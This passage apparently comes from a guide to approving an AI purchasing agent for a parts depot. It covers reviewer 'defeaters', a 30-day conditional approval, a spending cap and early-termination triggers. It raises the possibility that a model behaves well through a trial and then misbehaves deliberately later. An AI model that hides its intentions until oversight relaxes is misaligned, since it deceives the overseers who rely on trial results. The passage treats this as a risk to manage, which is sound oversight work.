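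If the agent passes, the reviewer can mark the defeater as resolved for ordinary mistakes. A model might still behave well for 25 days and misbehave deliberately later, so that doubt needs a separate card. The manager could accept this doubt for ordinary parts, where the spending cap limits the loss, and grant a 30-day approval. Full approval would have to wait until the host agreed to keep the model fixed or the depot could reliably detect a change.

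The manager signs a one-page record of the decision. It lists the agent's powers, the accepted risks, the open defeaters, the expiry date and the results that would end the approval early. If buyers find a sixteenth wrong order on day 18, the trial ends that day and they go back to placing the orders themselves.
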